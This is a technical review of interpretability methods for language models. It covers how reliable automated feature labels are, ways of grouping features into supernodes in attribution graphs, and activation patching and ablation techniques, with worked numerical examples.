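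In an attribution graph, a label based on the text that activates a feature helps explain the edges into that feature's node, but can be misleading about the edges out of it.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a feature's description directly from its decoder vector, so labelling the feature requires no activating text. The paper uses selected Neuronpedia descriptions for training and measures agreement with others like them, so the results don't show how often the model's descriptions are right.

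### Features that stay inactive on matching text

Even when a label accurately describes the passages that activate a feature, the feature may not be active on other passages like them. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on text similar to its activating passages. To measure it, they show a language model 15 activating passages, ask for 10 new ones with the same properties, and count how many activate the feature. They leave out the label so that a bad one can't affect the result. In early trials, adding automated labels made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

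They applied the test to 2,061 of the roughly one million features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues ran a blind comparison with human raters to check whether the new passages had failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations of its real activating passages. The raters found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real ones, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real passages. Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

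Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a more specific feature takes over some of the cases, as when a "US cities" feature isn't active on New York. These figures leave out rare features and features that need a longer context, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionary's sample.

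A feature with low sensitivity can still have a good label for a graph in which it appears, but its absence from a graph doesn't show that the labelled concept is absent from the prompt. For example, a prompt may contain a harmful request even if the "harmful request" feature is missing from its graph.

### Do the scores themselves hold up?

A useful score should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test with different passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) checked this for two models and about 250 features per experiment. Its reliability measure is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, and around 0 if none of it does.

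| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Each cell gives the results for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Simulation and detection scores depended heavily on which passages were sampled and hardly at all on how the label was worded. Under these two metrics, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable score overall, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Averages over many features were much steadier, but someone reading a graph needs to know whether one particular label is right.

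A repeatable score could still reflect something other than the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for shortcuts in the test items from 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. In passages where the feature was active, the software highlighted only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In the other passages, it based the number of highlights on the average number of all active tokens, including those below this threshold. As a result, inactive passages had 3.6 highlighted tokens on average, and active ones had 1.9.

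Chen wrote a rule that counts the highlights and ignores the label and the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The rule must be given the number of highlights in the inactive passages. A version that infers this number from the highlights in a run still beat the language models on 500 further GPT-2 features, by 0.902 to 0.844, but the result for a small set of Gemma runs was inconclusive.

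Simulation had a similar weakness. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak on the ninth token. Always predicting a peak in the middle gives a correlation of 0.732 without any label.

Scorers don't necessarily use a shortcut just because it exists. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same number of highlights, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also cut new passages at random positions and tested a commercial model called Jev on them. Jev's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. So labels do carry information, but the level of a published score is a poor guide to how much.

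Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts change which features rank highest, but the test was weak because it also missed a shortcut Chen had planted. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can achieve without the label.

### What a high score can hide

Kim and colleagues examined what goes wrong with individual labels. They took all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, with labels from three explainers and three scores for each label. Three specialists then sorted the features into five categories:

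- The labels describe the feature well.
- They miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- They miss a pattern in the context, such as the topic.
- The feature is noisy, with no coherent pattern to describe.
- Two features divide one concept in an arbitrary way.

In one example of the last category, a feature was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", which a second feature covered. Each label looked right until a specialist compared the two features.

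Each specialist sorted about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference answers for 233 features, which one of them had prepared with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which balances missed and false assignments and gives each category equal weight.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
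|---|---|
| Fixed rules using scores and feature statistics | 0.36 |
| One specialist plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three specialists combined | 0.62 |

The fixed rules classified 58% of the noisy features as "well explained" and only 10% as noisy. The specialists correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but they were also more likely to reject good labels. Missing a noisy feature matters because, if it has a plausible label, it could easily become a step in someone's account of a mechanism.

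The combined figure of 0.62 needs some caution because the reference set contains only features that at least one specialist had sorted by hand, so the group never had to rely on the classifier. On features that only the classifier had sorted, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.29. The specialists' estimate that noisy features make up 43% to 47% of the whole dictionary depends mostly on that classifier.

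### Agents that test their own labels

When a fixed sample of passages can't settle a question about a label, an agent, meaning a language model that can run tools over many steps, can write a new sentence and check whether the feature is active on it. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 starts with four possible labels based on the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly. It writes a test sentence for each label, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries a different sentence. It can keep several labels if the feature has several meanings.

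Neuronpedia labelled one transcoder feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the end of "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia's for this transcoder, using GPT-5 to write both sets. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that raise the feature's activation above half its maximum in the original sample. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on existing text.

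| Layer | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, agent | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The agent's labels and Neuronpedia's labels fit existing text almost equally well. But when sentences were written from Neuronpedia's labels, they strongly activated the feature at most a quarter of the time, a failure that an ordinary simulation score would not have detected. Sentences written from the agent's labels succeeded more often, but still less than half the time in the two later layers. The sample was only ten features per layer, and the agent had practised on a task very similar to this generative test.

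Liu and colleagues' agent also runs interventions, so it can refine labels for a feature's output. On 100 features, it scored 91.4% on their input test, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that writes its description in one pass. Part of this lead probably comes from the agent revising its labels until they pass these same tests. The agent uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, or roughly 150 million for a graph with 200 different features.

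### Are human labels still more reliable?

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues judged that human labels were generally more reliable than automated ones. Later results support this for labels that a model writes in one pass, especially the low generative accuracy on transcoder features and the noisy features that scoring fails to filter out. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats such labels with caution, using Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

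It is still an open question whether agents can label features as well as people can. Han and colleagues compared their agent with Neuronpedia, and Liu and colleagues compared theirs with other automated methods, but neither group had people label the same features from scratch. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that groups of nodes made by a model are as interpretable as groups made by people, but it measured this with automated metrics.

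Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Ameisen and colleagues found mistakes in their own labels for addition features when they tested the features on inputs outside the original samples. Agents now do a small version of this test automatically. A label tested on new text may therefore deserve more trust than an untested one, whoever wrote it. One specialist in the study by Kim and colleagues asked for a way to do such a test by typing in a sentence and seeing whether the feature was active.

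## How are features grouped, and does the grouping change the story?

Even with a good label on every node, a pruned graph is hard to read because many of its nodes do nearly the same thing. In the acronym graph, three features are active on the token "Digital". Each responds to the word in different letter cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for producing "DAG" on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit, called a supernode. Each box in their simplified diagrams is a supernode. The "say _A" box contains one feature, and the "say D_" box contains six.

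### Why a graph contains so many similar features

One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general concept among several narrower features. A researcher who wants a "say during" node then has to assemble it from several features, as the twelve "during" prompts showed. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "US cities" isn't active on a specific case such as New York, so a group for US cities also needs the New York feature.

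The repeated steps that lengthen per-layer transcoder graphs also add similar nodes. The steps may repeat because the residual stream's norm grows with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues observed in the 18-layer model. New information then outweighs the old unless later layers write the old information again.

A dictionary that contained both general and specific features might make much of the grouping unnecessary. Several researchers have proposed Matryoshka sparse autoencoders to learn such dictionaries. For now, researchers do most grouping after training, one graph at a time.

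### What belongs in a supernode

Ameisen and colleagues choose how to group nodes based on the claim they want to make about a mechanism. The nodes in a group, called a supernode, may be active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or have similar edges. They generally want these nodes to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. If one node promoted "DAG" and another suppressed it, a single arrow from the supernode to the output would misrepresent both.

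The edge from a source group S to a target group T is a weighted average over the nodes t in T:

edge(S→T) = Σ f_t · A′(S→t) / Σ f_t

Here A′(S→t) is the share of t's input that comes from all the nodes in S together, and f_t is the share that comes from outside t's own group. Suppose T has two nodes with external shares of 0.5 and 1.0, and they take 0.3 and 0.6 of their input from S. The edge is

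(0.5 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 1.0) = (0.15 + 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.5

A plain average would be 0.45. The first node gets less weight because half of its input comes from within the group, so it is weaker evidence of what drives the group from outside.

Grouping the same nodes differently can produce a different diagram. Suppose the first node gets the other half of its input from the second, and a researcher puts the two in separate supernodes. The diagram now has edges of 0.3 and 0.6 from S, plus a new edge of 0.5 from the second node to the first, so it gains an intermediate step even though the model hasn't changed. In the addition graph, merging "_6 + _9" with "sum = _5" would remove such a step.

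Manual grouping is also slow. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* estimates that a full graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but no automatic method covered all the kinds of grouping they needed. Three papers from 2026 try automatic grouping again, using different evidence about each node.

### Grouping by responses to new prompts

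*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to a few specially written prompts. It updates the 2025 paper on this method. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model lists the main concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and capital. It then writes four or five probe prompts with similar grammar, including "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature in the graph is active on each probe.

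The probes help identify features that are ambiguous on the original prompt. One feature peaks weakly on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for "is". On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and activates most strongly just before the words "capital city", so its name under Birardi and Paulo's rules is "Say (capital)".

The rules sort features into four roles, and the first rule that fits decides:

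| Role | Pattern over the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say X | Peaks almost entirely on function words, and is in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, without a sharp peak | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks mostly on content words, but not always the same one | Hopper |

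For a "say X" feature, the software searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that gives the feature its name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The rules depend on a fixed list of 87 English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

In the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human-made grouping of the same graph on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic grouping had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human one. Only grouped features count towards these scores, so the automatic grouping has a large advantage because it includes many more features.

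Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by changing them in the running model. For each of 49 other states, they suppressed that state's features, amplified the groups from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin".

| Features amplified | States redirected to Austin | Success per combination tried | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 of 49 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
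| Human supernodes | 38 of 49 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 | 12.2% | 100 |
| Human-chosen features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% | 3.4 |

The first column of results overstates the supernodes' advantage, because they had seven chances per state, one for each combination of the city, state and capital groups, while the ungrouped features had one. Success per combination is the fairer comparison, and the supernodes still lead on it. The shuffled labels failed, which is good evidence that the labels carry information. However, two groupings of very different sizes scored almost the same, so the test can't show which of them better describes the mechanism.

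Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, automatic supernodes redirected the answer in 72.8% of cases and random features in 0.7%. The 72.8% rate uses the best combination and strength found for each pair. With all three groups at one fixed strength, the rate was 31.5%. On other subjects, the best-case rate ranged from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

Some failures suggest that a group's name doesn't match what its features represent. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus, amplifying the "company" group produced "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The group apparently represented the product more than the company.

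### Grouping by descriptions

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* groups features using only written descriptions of them. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, the model's three most likely next tokens and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and proposes groups. It then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and a final pass merges, renames or drops groups. The instructions require it to keep "say X" features separate from features for X itself. Each graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

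The paper compares the results with human groupings of the features in 15 graphs. In one test, a language model reads a summary of a supernode and tries to pick its member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it tries to pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

| Grouping | Picks the right feature | Picks the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
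| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of description that the test uses, whereas people could also use the graph's edges and positions. The second test uses actual text, and the difference there is negligible. Both tests measure whether a group has a coherent theme, but features with a common theme can play different roles in the mechanism. The automatic method ignores layers, token positions and edges, so it can't check whether the features in a group promote one another or affect later nodes in the same direction. On addition prompts, its groups were too coarse to show the known steps.

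The instructions also tell the language model to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or its likely answer. This makes diagrams tidier but could remove evidence of an unexpected mechanism. The method can still keep some unexpected groups. For the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", it found groups related to rivers, although the prompt never mentions water. The model continues this prompt with "Fork", and its longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

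### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to group MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, though the procedure would work for either. For each neuron and prompt, it computes how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron adds to each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar if both sets of values match.

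Arora and colleagues combine the input and output similarities by setting negative values to zero and taking the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, the result is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. If their output effects are opposed, the result is zero, however similar their inputs are. The method averages the results over all prompts where both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups whose members are similar to each other.

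Arora and colleagues also turn the loose criteria for a supernode into three measurements. With 64 clusters on a set of questions about state capitals, they obtained:

| Measurement | Their method | Standard k-means clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (silhouette score, from −1 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Unevenness of cluster sizes (lower is better) | 0.39 | 4.16 |
| Pairs in a cluster with opposite effects on every output | 0.0% | 10.3% |

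Their method almost eliminates groups that mix opposite effects. But its silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many neurons are nearly as similar to those in a neighbouring cluster as to those in their own. The cluster boundaries therefore depend partly on the algorithm and on the number of clusters, which the researchers chose by hand.

How features are grouped can change the explanation a reader takes from the graph. In earlier analyses by hand, "Dallas" and "Texas" are separate supernodes, and the model gets from the city to the state and then to the capital. The automatic clustering of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct combined them in a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas". Setting that cluster to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so it matters to the answer. But a diagram with this cluster has no arrow from Dallas to Texas, so a reader couldn't tell that the model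 takes two steps.

### The researcher's freedom, and how to check a grouping

Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, but left readers to judge this by inspecting the features. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their displayed subgraphs account for, because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". This is a reasonable way to make a diagram readable, but researchers' choices about which nodes to merge and which to leave out affect the story, and they have no metric for detecting a poor choice. The completeness and replacement scores they report are for whole graphs, before or after automatic pruning.

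The comparisons above are between a program's grouping and a person's, so they don't show how much two people would differ. To check this, several people could group the same graph independently. Their agreement could be measured with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on the number of node pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than expected by chance. Suppose one person divides six nodes into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another moves only c to the second group. They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but the index is only 0.32.

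Birardi and Paulo used this index to compare their four roles with the clusters that a standard algorithm found in the same measurements. With four clusters, the index was about 0.51, so the roles only partly follow real structure. Three methods for estimating the natural number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13. The exact thresholds mattered less, since moving any one of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

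A grouping should also recur across similar prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* tried 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, and found a supernode for the state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the method did not group them. This is encouraging for one well-studied step, but it does not test whether the other groups recur or whether the edges between them stay the same.

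For a single graph, a researcher can split or merge the doubtful groups, recompute the edges with the formula above, and check whether the main path still appears. Publishing the alternatives would let readers see which steps depend on a particular grouping. Regrouping is especially useful before testing whole supernodes in the running model, since changing "Dallas" and "Texas" together can't show whether one activates the other.

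## How is a feature changed inside the running model?

A researcher who suspects that the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features can suppress "Dallas", let the original model finish processing the prompt, and check whether "Texas" weakens. The general technique, activation patching, is older than attribution graphs and works on any part of a network.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means replacing some of a model's internal activations during a run and measuring what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

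1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save some activations, such as the output of one MLP.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the same activations with the saved ones.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the test doesn't detect components that handle only those shared properties. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

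A normalised score makes results comparable across prompts. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tables of data, uses

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the output on the original input, "corrupted" is the output on the altered one, and "patched" is the output when clean activations go into the corrupted run. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching Colosseum activations into the Louvre run raises the difference to 2, the restoration is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

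Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. If component C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Suppressing a feature on the original prompt is like corrupting A, so it can miss a feature that has a backup.

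### Which value to put in

Researchers can take a feature's new value from a second prompt or set it another way. The table shows the main options for a feature with an activation of 4.

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over a set of texts |
| Resample ablation | The feature's activation on another prompt from the set |
| Steering with a factor of −1 | −4 |
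| Steering with a factor of 3 | 12 |

To insert a feature that is inactive on the prompt, the researcher gives it a positive activation, often based on its value on another prompt where it is active. A steering factor alone can't do this, because it multiplies the feature's current activation, which is zero.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for most components. An attention head or a whole MLP may never output anything close to zero in normal use, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes zero ablation as typically outside the range of states that occur in training. Transcoder features, however, have an activation of zero on almost every token, so mean ablation over general text gives nearly the same result as zero ablation.

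Zero ablation and mean ablation give different results when the average comes from prompts similar to the one under study. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for the capital of a state, a "capital" feature is active on all of them, so mean ablation leaves it close to its usual strength, while zero ablation removes it.

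Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and a later feature activates only when the first is above 3. The mean is 2, so mean ablation always leaves the later feature inactive, while resample ablation leaves it active half the time. Resampling has the advantage of using only values that the feature actually takes.

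Even natural values can combine into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

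Researchers haven't settled on one best replacement value for ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss, so that the test measures the loss of information rather than the damage from an odd value. The choice can affect conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

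### Estimating an effect without making the change

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation tested. Attribution patching, despite its similar name, changes nothing inside the model. It estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which give the rate at which the output would change with each activation. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) puts the total at two forward passes and one backward pass, and gives the estimate as

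estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

If a feature's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change, so it fails when a feature crosses its threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and a preactivation of 1.2, of which an earlier feature contributes 0.4. The gradient predicts that removing the earlier feature lowers the activation from 1.2 to 0.8. But 0.8 is below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0.

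Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Across five pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. For one pair, the graph's predictions of the next layer's activations had a median error of 0.74, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Updating the set of active features cut the error to 0.12.

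The more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's output on a test of subject–verb agreement. Features that became active or inactive implied a larger change than the model made.

Gradient estimates can also vary with the data. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a leading gradient-based method finds different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same source or rephrase the prompts. Gradients are useful for finding candidates among thousands of features, but testing a candidate requires changing it and running the model.

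### From a steering factor to a change in the model

The original model has no transcoder features that a researcher could turn up or down. It has MLP outputs, so the researcher has to translate a change in a feature into a change in those outputs. If a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, the feature contributes a · d(ℓ) to that layer's MLP output. Multiplying the activation by a steering factor M turns this into M · a · d(ℓ), so the output changes by

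Δy(ℓ) = (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor of 0 subtracts the feature's contribution once, which is zero ablation. A factor of −1 subtracts the contribution twice, which reverses its sign without changing its size. For an inserted feature, the change is the new activation times d(ℓ). For a supernode, it is the sum of the changes for its features.

Researchers add this change to the MLP's true output, not to the transcoder's approximation of it. This preserves whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and a factor of 1 leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

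Changing a feature in a per-layer transcoder means changing the output of one layer. An edge from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature combines the feature's effects through several layers, so changing the output of a single layer would test only part of the edge.

### Why adding the change at every layer counts it twice

Ameisen and colleagues avoid adding Δy(ℓ) to each MLP's output as the model runs, because this risks counting the feature's effect twice. In the original model, part of the layer 8 MLP's output may be a response to the layer 7 MLP's output. A CLT feature that reads at layer 7 can learn to supply both the layer 7 output and that response, so its decoder vector for layer 8 already includes the response. If a researcher adds the feature's change at layer 7, the layer 8 MLP responds to it, and adding the feature's change at layer 8 adds the same response again.

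Constrained patching avoids the repetition by fixing the outputs in advance:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt, and record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers, and add Δy(ℓ) to the recorded MLP output of each layer in the range.
3. Run the model again with these new outputs in place of whatever the MLPs in the range would now compute.
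4. After the last layer in the range, let the MLPs respond normally, and measure the result.

Suppose the MLP outputs along one direction are 5 at layer 7 and 4 at layer 8, and the feature contributes 2 of the first and 1 of the second. Multiplying the feature by −1 subtracts twice its contribution from each output, which is 4 at layer 7 and 2 at layer 8.

| | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 5 | 4 |
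| Part supplied by the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained patching | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Adding the change during the run | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

In the last row, the MLP in layer 8 reacts to the change in layer 7 by lowering its output from 4 to 3. The method then subtracts 2 more, so the output falls by 3 instead of 2. The excess is small here, but it can grow when a feature writes to a dozen layers, because each layer reacts to all the changes before it.

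Constrained patching also has a drawback, because the fixed outputs block real consequences of the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, suppressing a layer 1 feature may weaken another feature in layer 3. But the outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so the weaker feature can't affect them.

### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets the features within the range respond to the change. After changing one feature, the researcher recomputes the features in the next layer from the altered residual stream and uses their new activations to compute the next change. The researcher repeats this for each layer to the end of the range. The original model then runs from the resulting state.

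To extend the example, suppose another feature supplies 2 of the original 4 at layer 8 and depends on what layer 7 wrote. Constrained patching holds its contribution at 2, so the layer's output is 2. If the contribution falls to 0.5 under iterative patching, the output is 0.5 instead.

This is more complete in one sense, but the responses within the range come from the transcoder rather than the original MLPs, so they are right only if the transcoder imitates the MLPs well on inputs the researcher has altered. Each layer also has to encode and decode the features again, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the errors can cascade. They prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits the indirect effects that could obscure the result.

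Li's measurements suggest that large factors make such recomputation harder. Multiplying one feature by 4 changed which features were active in the next layer in 95% to 99% of cases, compared with 19% to 25% for a factor of 0.9. How much of the total change comes from features switching on or off depends on the rule for activating them. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, these switches accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change after a zero ablation (measured by squared size). In an autoencoder whose features rise smoothly from zero, they accounted for only 5%. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues give each feature its own threshold, so features can jump from zero there too, but Li did not measure how often.

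### Choosing the layers

The range of layers has to be long enough to include most of what the feature writes, but short enough that later features can still respond. If it extended to the final layer, every MLP output would be fixed, and the experiment would not show how the model responds.

The graph indicates where the range should end. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on the "dag" logit mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended into the layers containing these intermediate features. They tested this by keeping the start at layer 1 and trying each possible end layer.

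In their main experiments on this prompt, they chose, for each supernode, whichever end layer suppressed the logit most, so the effects they report are the largest the method could produce, not typical ones. In a broader test of every feature in 20 graphs, they instead used a fixed range that they describe as arbitrary, from the feature's own layer to two layers above it.

The end of the range also determines which results are informative. If the range ends at the layer where a target feature reads its input, and the attention patterns are fixed, the change in that target follows from the same arithmetic as the edge, so the informative results are the effects further along the path.

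### Frozen or free attention

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their values from the unchanged run. A change at "Dallas" can then still reach the end of the prompt, but it can't alter how strongly one token attends to another. The same is true in the graph, so the experiment is a fair test of the graph's edges.

If a researcher lets the attention patterns change, the result is closer to what would happen in normal use. However, a surprising result could then mean either that the edges are wrong or that the feature acts through attention in a way the graph leaves out. Running the intervention both with the patterns fixed and with them free to change separates these explanations. A large difference between the two results shows that part of the effect comes from changes in attention.

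### What to measure

The most direct way to check an edge is to measure the activation of the features it leads to. Ameisen and colleagues add up the activations in each supernode and report the total as a fraction of its original value. If a supernode's three features fall from 3, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0, the supernode is at 50%.

Researchers can measure the output using logits, probabilities or the rank of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, such as those for "Rome" and "Paris". Components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to this difference also roughly add up. Probabilities don't add up this way, because raising a logit by 2 lifts a probability of 50% to 88%, but lifts a probability of 0.2% to only about 1.5%. Rank is coarser still, because it changes only when one token overtakes another.

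The logit difference can also be misleading. A patch that only damages the model tends to make the output less certain, which lowers the logit of the leading answer. If that answer was wrong, the difference improves even though the patch has done nothing to restore the right one. Checking each logit separately reveals the problem.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know how much a feature matters without choosing an answer in advance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the change:

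KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a token's original probability, q is its new one, and the sum covers all tokens. If two tokens each had a probability of 0.5 and now have 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). It is zero only if nothing has changed. Ameisen and colleagues used this measure to check whether features with high influence in a graph also have large effects when ablated. Its weakness is that it counts every change equally, including a shift between "the" and "a" that has no bearing on the question.

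### Why zero is often not enough

Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative factors to change the model's prediction, even though setting a feature to zero should be a sufficient test if the feature plays the role its graph suggests. When they inserted features, they often needed activations well above the features' typical values. They describe their choice of factors as somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms only incompletely.

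Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative factor can make up for parts of the mechanism that the researcher hasn't found. Individual features often contribute only part of a step, and the rest comes from similar features or from the part of the MLP output that the transcoder doesn't reconstruct. Suppose a model represents "Texas" with a total strength of 10, and the features in the supernode supply 4 of it. Setting them to zero leaves 6, which may still be enough for the model to answer "Austin". Multiplying them by −1 leaves 2, and multiplying them by −1.5 leaves 0.

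Constrained patching adds to the shortfall because it leaves out whatever the feature writes after the end of the range and blocks some indirect effects within the range.

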